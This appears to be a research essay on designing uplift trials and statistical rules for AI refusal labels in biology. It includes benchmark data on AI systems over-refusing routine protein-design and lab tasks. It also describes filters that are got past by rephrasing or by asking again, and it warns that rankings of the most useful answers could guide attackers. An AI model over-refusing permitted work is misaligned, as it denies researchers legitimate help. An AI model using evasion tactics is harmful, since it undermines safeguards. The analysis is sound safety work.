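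The measurements are very noisy. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points across categories, and researchers measure each one with 75 people per arm, giving a standard error of 8.2 points. Even perfect ratings would correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.24, so they would barely help, although measuring 20 categories separately would already have taken 3,000 people.

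The method is more promising for predicting participants' outcomes. Thousands of people could write a laboratory plan, and a smaller random sample of them could then carry out their plans. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that if predictions explain half of the variation in outcomes, researchers need about half as many real outcomes. In a comparison of two arms, the predictions have to explain differences between people *within* each arm. If their correlation with success were 0.9, the number of people who must do laboratory work to detect a 2-point effect would fall from 9,800 per arm to about 1,900.

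*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses predictions in a simpler way, to adjust for chance differences between the arms. Random assignment keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor. If the predictions explained a quarter of the variation in success, the MDE of a trial with 75 people per arm would fall from 23 points to 20. The adjustment makes the estimate of total uplift more precise but doesn't divide it among categories.

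The average can be correct even if the raters put the categories in the wrong order. Suppose a second group of raters gave the same 100 scores in reverse, so that the category the first group considered most dangerous came last. The average rating would still be 3 points, and the corrected average would still have no systematic error, but the two groups would recommend refusing opposite categories. Even if the ratings were perfect, researchers would have to test about 136 categories to confirm with 80% power that the ratings tracked the measured effects, which would take roughly 20,000 people at 75 per arm.

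*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) extends the method to many categories at once by combining it with partial pooling. It moves each noisy estimate towards the average prediction for that category, rather than towards an average shared by all categories. Suppose the ratings are typically wrong by 2 points and each measurement has a standard error of 8.2 points. The shrinkage formula then gives the measurement only about 6% of the weight, so a category with a rating of 2 points and a measured effect of 10 would end up at about 2.5 points.

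This is a sensible use of weak data, but almost all the detail then comes from the ratings. Li and Ignatiadis also choose the amount of shrinkage to minimise the average error across all categories, so the error in any one category could still be large.

The correction also assumes that the tested categories are a random sample of those that need labels. Uplift trials use harmless substitute tasks, so the sample can't include the most dangerous categories. For those categories, all the detail comes from the ratings, and researchers have to assume that the raters' average error is the same as on the harmless tasks.

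## Could a trial be designed to support finer labels?

Experts can rate every category separately, but checking their ratings requires trials that measure the effect of refusing a category. A trial of AI access can't measure that effect, because everyone in the AI arm has help with every category.

To measure the effect of a category, researchers have to randomise access to it. They could withhold the category from one arm, switch several categories on and off independently, or decide at random whether to answer each question. These designs need very different numbers of people, and only a withholding arm directly measures the effect of a refusal label.

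### Withholding one category

The simplest design gives both arms the AI and uses a filter in one arm to block a single category, such as molecular cloning. The difference between the arms' success rates is the marginal effect of refusal, including whatever people do after a refusal, such as rephrasing the question, trying another method or watching a video. An internet-only arm would also estimate the total uplift, but a developer doesn't need that estimate to judge the label.

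This design is practical if the category is a bottleneck. Detecting a 20-point fall takes fewer than 200 people in total and a 12-point fall about 440, but a 2-point fall takes 19,600.

The result also depends on the filter and on what people see when it blocks an answer. If the filter misses a fifth of the relevant answers, the measured effect might shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need 56% more people. The effect could shrink much more, because a persistent user may need only one answer to get through. If the filter also blocks neighbouring topics, the trial measures the effect of blocking those too. Claude Fable 5's classifier passes requests to a less capable model, so a trial in which the AI declined instead would probably overstate what that classifier prevents. Researchers should therefore test the filter and fallback that the developer intends to use.

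### Switching four categories on and off

Testing several categories this way takes a separate arm for each. A factorial design avoids this by assigning each category independently, so that every participant contributes to every comparison. *MCMTC* (Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter, 2022), a guide to choosing trial designs, gives an example with 400 people trying to quit tobacco. Half get daily text messages and half don't, and half of each group get online sessions. Researchers can compare the 200 who get messages with the 200 who don't, then regroup the same 400 people to judge the sessions.

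Suppose 40% of people finish a task when the AI refuses four categories of request, and 60% finish when it refuses none. If the categories' effects are equal and additive, refusing each one lowers the completion rate by 5 percentage points. For each participant, software randomly turns refusals on or off for each category for the whole trial, which gives 16 combinations. Detecting a 5-point effect takes 1,568 people in each group being compared.

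| Design | Total people for four 5-point effects |
|---|---|
| Four separate two-arm trials | 12,544 |
| One full-access arm and four withholding arms | 7,840 |
| Factorial design with 196 people per combination | 3,136 |

The factorial design needs the fewest people, but it measures a slightly different effect. Its main effect compares everyone who had category A with everyone who didn't, and half of each group lacked category B. A developer considering a label for A wants to know the effect of removing A while B, C and D stay available.

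| How the four categories combine | Effect of refusing A alone | Main effect of A in the factorial trial |
|---|---|---|
| They add up | 5 points | 5 points |
| They substitute for each other | 0 points | 2.5 points |
| Each is a necessary step | 20 points | 2.5 points |

If the categories are substitutes, only people who lack all four drop to 40%. One in eight of those without A also lacks the other three, so their average is 57.5%, compared with 60% for people with A. If every category is necessary, only one in eight of the people with A also has the other three, so their average is 42.5%, compared with 40% for people without A. The main effect of A is 2.5 percentage points in both cases, although refusing A alone would achieve nothing if the categories are substitutes and would remove the entire uplift if every category is necessary.

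The trial does contain the right comparison, between the 196 people who had everything and the 196 who lacked only A. With groups of that size, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is about 14 points. Researchers would almost certainly detect a necessary step worth 20 points but would usually miss a 5-point effect.

A compromise would be to withhold each category from a quarter of participants instead of half. Most participants would then have most categories, as they would under a single label. The main effect would become 0.3 points for substitutes and 8.4 for necessary steps, which are at least clearly different. Detecting a 5-point additive effect would take about 4,180 participants instead of 3,136.

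*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) describes two traditions that disagree about when to use factorial designs. One uses them to answer several questions in one trial, assuming that the treatments don't affect each other's results. The ISIS-2 trial, for example, tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug together in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. The other tradition began with agricultural experiments and uses factorial designs partly to find out how treatments interact. A trial meant to support refusal labels belongs in the second tradition, because assuming no interactions would rule out both substitutes and necessary steps.

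Interactions can take more participants to detect than this literature suggests. *The OPTIMISE study protocol* describes a plan to test four ways of improving people's blood glucose with 80 participants, five in each of 16 combinations. It gives the interactions the same power as the main effects, which seems to contradict Gelman's warning that interactions take many more people. The discrepancy arises because statisticians in this tradition define an interaction as half the difference between a treatment's effects in two settings. Halving the difference also halves its standard error, so the claim of equal power holds only when the full difference is twice the main effect.

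Eighty people are enough for that protocol because it uses a continuous score, adjusts for an earlier measurement of the same score and is designed to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. On a task that people either finish or don't, comparing two groups of 40 gives an MDE of about 31 percentage points.

### Tossing a coin for each answer

A micro-randomised trial repeatedly randomises treatment for the same person. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, developed the design for HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app could randomly send a suggestion or not, and researchers would count the person's steps over the next hour. The trial needed only 32 to 193 people to detect average effects of 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations, depending on the size of the effect and how often people could receive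 suggestions.

The sample sizes are small because each person provides up to 210 comparisons, many of them between that person's own behaviour at different times. Liao and colleagues also assume that the effect changes smoothly over the six weeks. Without such an assumption, estimating the effect at a single moment would take about as many people as an ordinary trial.

In an uplift trial, software could randomly withhold some answers, and researchers could score the next decision each person made. This would avoid the main problem with transcripts, because everyone in the comparison would have asked for help and who got it would be random. The 77 people in Active Site's LLM arm sent about 850 prompts each. If those prompts fell evenly into ten categories and each led to a decision with about a 50% success rate, the MDE for the immediate effect of answers in each category would be around 3.5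 points. If the effect also varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the MDE would be nearly 5 points.

Laboratory work rarely produces a result that can be scored after every prompt, though, because participants may ask dozens of questions before they learn whether a step worked. Researchers would have to score something earlier, such as a choice of materials, and the miscoded requests in Active Site's cloning data show how easy it is to make errors in such scoring.

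Distinguishing between kinds of help also still requires many participants. In *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, Lin and Qian (2026) work through an example modelled on a trial of Drink Less, an app for reducing harmful drinking. Without a notification, people opened the app 3.6% of the time. One type of message made this 3.27 times as likely (roughly 12%), and the other 3.62 times (roughly 13%). Telling the two messages apart would take 1,197 people with 30 randomisations each. By a rough calculation, a few dozen people would be enough to show that either message worked.

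A more basic problem is that people can ask again. If the software withholds half of all answers, someone who asks three times has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one. Under a refusal label, the model would decline every time. Lin and Qian point out that the effect they estimate depends on the trial's randomisation policy and is not the difference between always giving a treatment and never giving it. A micro-randomised trial could therefore find that withholding an answer has little effect, only because people soon get it by asking again.

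Researchers could reduce this problem by withholding a category for a week at a time. Over eight weeks, the 77 people would provide only 616 comparisons per category, and the MDE would rise to about 11 points. People would also remember what they had learned in earlier weeks. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) places such trials in an optimisation phase, after which researchers test the finished package in an ordinary randomised trial. A developer could use such trials to choose candidate labels and then test the whole set with a withholding arm.

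### From the next step to the finished task

Help that clearly improves the next step may barely change how many people finish the task. Suppose an answer raises success at one step from 50% to 70%, but only a tenth of the people who pass that step complete the rest of the task. The answer then raises final success from 5% to 7%, an increase of 2 percentage points instead of 20. The effect could be even smaller if the people who needed the answer are also more likely to fail later.

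Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. With five independent attempts at that step, 97% of people would pass without the answer and almost 100% with it. The answer saves time, which may matter to someone with a deadline, but it has little effect on how many people eventually succeed. In Active Site's trial, which allowed unlimited attempts, the LLM arm did better on most steps but did not complete the core sequence more often.

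The early outcome may also rank the treatments in the wrong order. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions, then measured how much their attitudes changed and whether they signed. Across 15 experimental conditions, the effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of only 0.05. In a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies, giving people information was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for the best strategy.

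With only 15 conditions, a true correlation as high as 0.5 would still fit the data, and laboratory work isn't much like signing a petition. The result is still a good reason to check whether next-step effects predict final ones. Before using next-step effects for labels, researchers would need trials that measure both outcomes and show that categories with large next-step effects also have large final effects.

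### What tens of thousands of people can show

Researchers can make much finer comparisons when an outcome takes minutes to measure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with an LLM and rated their agreement with related statements before and after. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts, such as an instruction to tell stories or to provide facts and evidence.

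The prompt that emphasised information was 2.29 points more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best prompt was 1.37 points more persuasive (0.92 to 1.81). Labels require this sort of comparison between kinds of response, and both intervals extend less than half a point on either side of the estimate.

Even so, the estimates are averages over many issues and models. If participants were spread evenly, there would be about 109 per issue, or 14 for each combination of issue and prompt. The sample was large enough to rank some strategies overall, but not to identify the best one for each issue.

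Andrew Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice, published in *Nature Medicine*, had 1,298 participants and ten scenarios. Participants used either one of three LLMs or, in the control group, any source they liked to identify a likely condition and decide what to do about it. The LLMs alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

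With four groups of about 325 people, this sample supports conclusions about access to a particular LLM across the scenarios. If each person did two scenarios, each group would have around 65 answers per scenario, giving an MDE of about 25 points. The study was large for uplift research but too small to give precise results for each scenario.

Laboratory trials can't match these sample sizes because each result takes so long to produce. Active Site's 153 participants spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory. The persuasion experiments had 500 times as many participants, but their more than 91,000 conversations averaged nine minutes each, or about 14,000 hours in total. Laboratory participants also need equipment, supplies and staff who can keep them safe, while survey participants can take part at home.

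### Simulated users and stand-in tasks

An LLM can simulate a novice, which would let a developer run thousands of attempts with each category switched on or off. The simulations would need no laboratory space and could be repeated on every new model. They could at least show, at little expense, whether rewording a request easily gets around a refusal.

However, an LLM that plays a novice may already be able to produce the answer the filter blocks. It may also write clear questions and recognise bad advice more readily than a real novice would. At Active Site, Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, and a simulated user would have to reproduce such behaviour too. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients didn't predict the difficulties real people had with medical advice.

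Running more simulations reduces random error but not systematic error. If the simulated effect of refusing a category is typically wrong by 5 points, a million runs won't establish a real effect of 2 points. Researchers would have to show that refusing a category changes simulated and human success by similar amounts, not just that the average success rates match. To show this, they need human trials in which the model refuses some categories.

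Stand-in tasks make laboratory trials possible. Active Site's participants produced a harmless virus carrying the gene for a fluorescent protein, and graders could measure how much they had made. The trial didn't cover acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, so it can't support any label on help with those stages.

They also separated tasks that depend on each other in a real project. Participants received the DNA they needed for virus production, so they could attempt that task even if they had failed at cloning. Withholding answers about cloning would therefore have had little effect on success at virus production, even if it would have been decisive in a continuous project. To support refusal labels, a stand-in has to preserve which steps depend on each other as well as how difficult they are.

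Researchers could check stand-ins with the map of tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, but the minimum correlation in their appendix, 0.25, is an even looser standard than the one in their main text. At that correlation, uplift on one task would explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other, which is too little to decide between categories.

### What the options would cost

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 each. Multiplying that per-person figure by the number of participants overstates the cost of a larger trial. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, says in METR's account that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants.

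The table gives two rough cost estimates for each design. The higher one assumes that all costs grow with the number of participants. The lower one assumes that three-quarters of the $1.9 million is fixed, which leaves about $3,100 for each participant. The cost per participant would be hard to reduce much further, because someone who attended 37 four-hour sessions at $20 an hour would earn nearly $3,000.

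| Design | People | Three-quarters of costs fixed | All costs grow with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category withheld, 20-point effect | 196 | $2.0 million | $2.4 million |
| One category withheld, 12-point effect | 440 | $2.8 million | $5.5 million |
| Factorial design, four 5-point effects | 3,136 | $11 million | $39 million |
| Four withholding arms and a full-access arm, 5-point effects | 7,840 | $26 million | $97 million |
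| One category withheld, 2-point effect | 19,600 | $62 million | $243 million |

The lower prices are probably too optimistic for the larger designs. A trial with 3,136 people would be about twenty times the size of Active Site's, so it would need a larger laboratory and a team of more than four. Righetti considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, a bigger obstacle than money. He also expects trials with teams of experts to be considerably harder, since experts are hard to recruit and success on a novel design is hard to define.

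His point about fixed costs does favour factorial designs. Once a trial has enough people to detect an effect of a given size, switching one more category on or off requires little more than changing the filter. Detecting smaller effects requires more people, and the developer has to pay for them.

### Limits on measuring harm

A trial could not ethically measure the real harm that labels are meant to prevent, whatever its budget. Volunteers in a supervised laboratory may not behave like people who intend harm. Even a perfect estimate of success on a stand-in task would not show how many people would try the real task or what damage they would do.

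A withholding arm adds no new danger, since its participants get less help than people with the full model. The larger concern is the number of people a big trial would train. Sixty-two percent of Active Site's participants succeeded at cell culture, so a trial with 3,136 people might teach that skill to nearly 2,000. Universities teach cell culture routinely, but an ethics board would have good reason to object to training that many people in more hazardous techniques.

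The results could also be dangerous. Developers could use a precise ranking of the answers that most help novices to decide what to refuse, but attackers could use it to decide what to look for. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' results and authorised publication. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to review study plans before data collection and store the plans with restricted access. For a trial of individual categories, the estimates might also need restricted access, and outside researchers could not then check the labels based on them.

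## What label should a category get when the trial cannot tell?

Any trial produces an estimate with an interval around it, and the developer has to turn that interval into a label. When the trial is a realistic size, the interval often includes both a large uplift and no uplift.

### A rule with three outcomes

The developer first chooses a harm threshold, the smallest uplift that would justify refusing a category. It then compares the whole 95% interval with that threshold:

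- If the whole interval lies above the threshold, refuse.
- If the whole interval lies below it, allow.
- If the interval includes the threshold, call the category undetermined.

In the Active Site laboratory trial, for example, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that LLM access would multiply success on a similar new task by between 0.74 and 2.62.

| Harm threshold | Label | Probability that the true ratio is higher |
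|---|---|---|
| 1 (any uplift) | Undetermined | 85.5% |
| 2 (success doubles) | Undetermined | About 14% |
| 3 (success triples) | Allow | About 1% |

Hong and colleagues published the first probability. The other two assume that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve.

Only a threshold of 3 gives a definite label, and a developer who chose it would accept a lot of uplift. If 6.6% of people can finish a task with the internet, the AI could raise that to almost 20% without crossing the threshold. The developer also has to choose the threshold before seeing the interval. Otherwise it could choose 3 to get "allow" from these data, or 2 to avoid it.

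An "allow" label for a whole domain can sometimes apply to every category inside it. If AI help never makes people do worse, refusing one category can't remove more uplift than AI access provides in total, so an upper limit on the total applies to every category. A "refuse" label doesn't carry over to every category, because one category may supply all the uplift. The argument for "allow" fails if some answers mislead people, because good answers on one topic could raise success while bad answers on another lower it, leaving a total near zero. This could easily happen, since the models at Active Site often gave wrong advice about cloning.

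### Why "allow" needs its own power calculation

A non-significant result isn't enough for "allow", so researchers need an equivalence test. They assume that the AI's effect is at least as large as the threshold and look for evidence against that, whereas in an ordinary test they assume that the AI has no effect. A full equivalence test also checks for a large effect in the opposite direction, but a refusal label needs only the upper limit. Researchers often use a 90% interval for this, so the 95% interval in the three-way rule is slightly stricter.

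Such a test can be demanding. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that a system for screening genome-writing plans refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the system's true refusal rate were r, the chance of seeing no refusals would be (1 − r)²⁸⁸, which falls to 5% when r is 1.03%. The upper limit on the refusal rate is therefore 1.03%, which is below a 3% ceiling but just above a 1% ceiling.

Eleven more plans without a refusal would have met the 1% ceiling. But if the system's true refusal rate were 0.5%, it would have only a 22% chance of refusing none of the 299 plans, so it would usually fail the test even though its rate is below the ceiling. The calculation also treats the plans as independent, although they were variations on fixed templates.

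The same thing happens in uplift trials. The chance of a correct label depends on the gap between the true effect and the threshold, so the earlier sample-size formula needs that gap in place of the effect. With success rates near 50%, the number of people per arm for 80% power is:

n = 3.92 / (true effect − threshold)²

The table applies this to a threshold of 10 percentage points and gives the chance of each label in a trial with 75 people per arm.

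| True effect | Allow | Undetermined | Refuse | People per arm for an 80% chance of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 23% | 77% | Under 1% | 392 |
| 5 points | 9% | 91% | Under 1% | 1,568 |
| 10 points | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% | No number is enough |
| 20 points | Under 1% | 77% | 23% | 392 |
| 30 points | Under 1% | 31% | 69% | 98 |

A trial of this size would clear a category less than a quarter of the time, even if the AI's answers in it gave no help at all. To have an 80% chance of clearing such a category, the developer would need a threshold of about 23 points. Categories where the answers help a little are harder to clear, even when the help is well below the threshold. Researchers who want to be able to label a category "allow" therefore have to plan the trial for that, starting with a guess about how much the harmless categories really help.

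### Why most narrow categories stay undetermined

Dividing a domain into categories shrinks the gap between actual and tolerated uplift that a trial must detect. Suppose AI access adds 20 points, ten categories contribute equally, and the developer will tolerate 10 points in total. Each category then contributes 2 points, and its equal share of the tolerated uplift is 1 point. The gap falls from 10 points to 1, so the trial needs 39,200 people per arm instead of 392.

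With 75 people per arm, each of these categories has about a 95% chance of being labeled undetermined. More than a third of the few definite labels would be wrong, because random variation could push an estimate below the threshold almost as easily as above it.

The developer could keep the 10-point threshold for each separate category. Clearing a category that contributes 2 points would then take only about 610 people per arm. But all ten categories would qualify for "allow", and together they would provide twice the uplift the developer would tolerate.

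Most narrow categories will remain undetermined, except for a bottleneck, where refusal removes the full 20 points and the gap stays large. The labels of undetermined categories will depend on whether the developer refuses or allows them by default, so the same trial data could lead to nearly all ten categories being refused or nearly all ten being available.

### Anthropic's default

Developers have already had to choose defaults for whole models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes its approach as if-then commitments, under which a model that exceeds a certain capability level gets stricter safeguards. These commitments don't specify what to do when nobody can tell whether a model has exceeded that level.

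Anthropic published numerical thresholds for its Claude Opus 4 trial of plans to acquire a biological weapon. It judged that an uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5-fold or more would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25% ± 13% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, a 2.53-fold uplift.

That estimate is below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it close enough that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and its default was to add them. The uncertainty supports this reading, since each group had only eight to ten people. If the ± figures are 95% margins, the ratio could be from about 1.4 to 4.4. If they are standard deviations in groups of nine, it could be from about 1.7 to 3.6. Both ranges include 2.8, so the three-way rule gives "undetermined".

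This trial could not have reached the upper threshold. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as a sign of significant risk, but if that means the difference between average scores, the largest possible value was 0.75. The trial could support a finding of acceptable risk or be inconclusive, but it couldn't show significant risk by Anthropic's numbers.

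Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11% in the same trial, or 1.70 times the control score, and Anthropic concluded that the model didn't need the stronger safeguards. If the ± figures are 95% margins, its ratio could be as high as 3.0, so Sonnet 4 would also have been undetermined under a strict version of the rule. Anthropic had other evidence, including a finding by specialists at the consultancy Deloitte that Sonnet 4 was clearly less capable than Opus 4.

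Anthropic also used three zones for a test in which models worked alone on long virology tasks. A score below 50% ruled out the need for stronger safeguards, a score above 80% counted as evidence for them, and a score in between meant further evaluation was needed. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two tasks, both in the middle zone. The zones apply to the score itself and not to an interval around it, so a model can land outside the middle zone by chance.

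Anthropic's early preparation made the cautious default easier to follow. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began building the safeguards before any model required them, because it expected that one soon would. METR recommends this practice generally in its account of the Active Site trial. Classifiers for dangerous content probably take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to show uplift may have nothing ready when the result arrives.

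Anthropic has continued to make decisions about models and safeguards under uncertainty. It said deciding whether Mythos 5 could help create novel weapons was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the same threshold "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1 with its existing biological safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, "treating it as" able to help with known weapons.

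*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that safeguards have repeatedly gone beyond what the formal thresholds required. The post proposes warning levels that partial evidence would trigger, so that outsiders could see in advance how a company would handle unclear results. Google DeepMind already uses a similar level. According to Marshall and colleagues, the company judged Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but took precautions because the model had reached a lower alert threshold.

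### Amazon's threshold-exceedance framework

Gupta and colleagues published a framework in July 2026 that puts the burden of proof on showing uplift. It defines who counts as a non-expert and what an attack plan must cover, and it treats uplift as material only if the gain is significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

One of the framework's supporting criteria is whether specialists rate the model's instruction as expert-level at least 10% of the time. Another compares the estimated chance of success with how often past plotters succeeded.

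| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level ratings | Estimated chance of success | Threshold from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

For the first three domains, success means delivering a weapon. For the nuclear domain, it means acquiring and smuggling the material.

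Every domain passed the test for expert-level instruction, so that test did not distinguish them. The thresholds in the last column vary much more. The radiological estimate of 23% passed because its threshold was only 7%, and it would have failed the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The 7% comes from 3 cases out of 42, which are compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 19.5%. The 23% estimate is above that whole range, but a harm threshold can be as uncertain as the result compared with it.

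The test for material uplift has only two outcomes, so an imprecise result counts the same as good evidence that the model didn't help. An equivalence test could distinguish the two. If scores had a standard deviation of a fifth of the scale and the model gave no true gain on a measure, comparing 45 AI-assisted plans with 90 unaided ones would have about a 78% chance of showing that the gain was below the one-tenth threshold. Publishing an interval for each measure would therefore be useful, even though the chance of showing this for every measure at once would be lower.

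In the other domains, Gupta and colleagues still gave medium priority to finding out why the model had helped people produce expert-level nuclear plans, and low-to-medium priority to several chemical and biological questions. But the formal rule requires no mitigation in a domain with weak evidence, whereas Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because its evidence was inconclusive.

### Weighing probability against stakes

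A default treats every undetermined category alike, although some could lead to far worse outcomes than others. The expected-loss rule takes this into account. A developer should refuse a category when:

probability of uplift × harm if there is uplift > benefit lost by refusing

Equivalently, it should refuse when the probability of uplift is greater than the benefit lost divided by the harm.

Suppose the trial result for each of two categories is the Active Site interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The developer considers a doubling of success dangerous, and the probability of at least that much uplift is about 14% for both. Refusing either category would deprive legitimate users of 10 units of benefit. The expected harm from a doubling is 1,000 units for a category connected with a disease that could spread widely, and 50 units for one connected with a weapon that has only local effects.

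| Category | Probability × harm | Benefit lost | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease that spreads widely | 0.14 × 1,000 = 140 | 10 | Refuse |
| Weapon with local effects | 0.14 × 50 = 7 | 10 | Allow |

The same weak data support opposite labels for the local weapon and the spreading disease. Another trial would be most useful for the local weapon, because its label would change if the probability rose from 14% to just over 20%, which a modest amount of new evidence could do. The label for the spreading disease would change only if the probability fell below 1%.

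The harm is much harder to estimate than the probability. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says that staff debate both how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully. If estimates of harm differ by a factor of 100, so do the probabilities at which refusal becomes worthwhile. A perfect trial could raise the probability in this example by at most a factor of seven, from 14% to 100%. People who agree about the trial may therefore still disagree about the label because they estimate the harm differently.

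Refusal also prevents harm only if users can't get the answer elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive of the 52 models they tested, answered 95% of the prompts their specialists wanted models to refuse. They didn't grade the answers for accuracy, so a more capable model might still help users much more. Legitimate users can switch models too. In one example from Constantinides and Quick's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples, and an open-weight model gave a good answer for five cents. Such alternatives reduce both the harm a refusal prevents and the benefit it removes.

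### What refusing legitimate biology costs

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how often models refuse harmless or routine requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same protein-design tasks with three kinds of target: ordinary human proteins, proteins from moderately risky organisms, and toxins or proteins from the most tightly controlled organisms. The wording was nearly constant, so the results show how much refusals depended on the target. The table compares these results with those from BioTIER, SecureBio's set of expert-labelled prompts.

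| Model | Benign prompts refused, BioTIER | Benign prompts refused, RefusalBench | Highest-risk prompts refused, RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 77% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 32% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 58% | 88% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 3% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 4% | 17% |

How often models refuse legitimate requests depends heavily on which requests researchers count as legitimate. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of BioTIER's benign prompts, which include basic biology and general questions about risky subjects, but it refused more than half of RefusalBench's, which all concern protein design. Across four Claude models, the refusal rate for benign prompts also varied by task, from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 100% for improving a protein's stability, although only three benign prompts concerned stability.

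Stricter refusals don't always bring more protection. Opus 4.6 refused 33% of RefusalBench's benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 77%, but both refused every highest-risk prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved in a more useful way. When Marshall and colleagues retested it after a few weeks, its refusal rate on dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate on benign prompts had changed by no more than about two percentage points.

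*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on longer tasks. It used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 others written with a hazard hidden in the attached data. The 16 combinations of model and agent software refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Most refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

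Most refusals came from companies' filters before the model could examine the data. For GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Systems that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones (r = 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to vocabulary. A filter that looks mainly at words can block routine work and still miss the hazards it is meant to stop.

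These rates are good evidence that over-refusal is common in some systems, but they don't measure the lost benefit used in the expected-loss rule. A refusal may delay a student by a minute, or it can stop an automated project halfway through. Refusal may also be right for some routine tasks. Wintermute and colleagues say that publication doesn't make a task perfectly safe, and that no single refusal profile is right for every setting. A service for verified scientists could reasonably answer more questions than a public chatbot.

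### Three positions on the default

One position is that developers should refuse any category unless a trial has ruled out dangerous uplift. A biological attack could spread far beyond its target, while a developer can lift an unnecessary refusal within weeks. Trials may also underestimate what a determined person could do. METR notes that participants may take time to learn to use AI well, and that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A null result from novices with a few hours of training could therefore be too reassuring.

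Assuming uplift until a trial rules it out works better for whole models than for narrow categories. Ruling out even a 10-point effect takes hundreds of people per arm, so applying this rule to every category would mean refusing almost all of biology. Anthropic applies its strongest filters to models whose uplift it can't rule out, but it says the filters block only "a narrow class of potentially harmful information", which it has to define by some means other than the trial.

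The opposite position is to restrict only what trials have shown to be dangerous. Over-refusal affects researchers now, whereas the harm is mostly hypothetical. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the US produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. If skill were the main obstacle, we might expect more attacks. Developers can also tighten safeguards on a model they host if a later trial finds uplift. METR considers a few months of higher risk potentially tolerable when misuse is unlikely, though not for releases that a developer can't reverse.

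The rarity of attacks by trained biologists is mainly evidence that few of them want to carry one out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about people who have the motive but lack the skill, and AI could help them gain it. The larger problem with waiting for measured uplift is low statistical power. A trial with 75 people per arm would give "refuse" only 23% of the time when the true effect was twice a 10-point threshold. Many dangerous categories would therefore stay available because nobody had run a large enough trial.

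A third position is to use trials to decide how cautious to be about a domain and have experts assign the finer labels. Trials can estimate total uplift much more precisely than how it divides among categories, and experts can judge which steps are hazardous without waiting for a trial with 39,200 people per arm. Experts can also consider severity and legitimate use, which a trial of stand-in tasks doesn't measure. This position fits the statistical evidence better than the other two and resembles what several developers already do.

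Its weakness is that the expert labels remain largely untested. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that classifying prompts involves subjective judgements about risk, even with several rounds of review. A significant trial result for a whole domain could make hundreds of these labels look better supported than they are. Developers could reduce this problem by recording whether each label is based on a measured effect, an expert's estimate of uplift or a default for undetermined categories. Experts could then revisit the defaults first when new evidence arrived or when legitimate users reported that refusals caused them serious problems.
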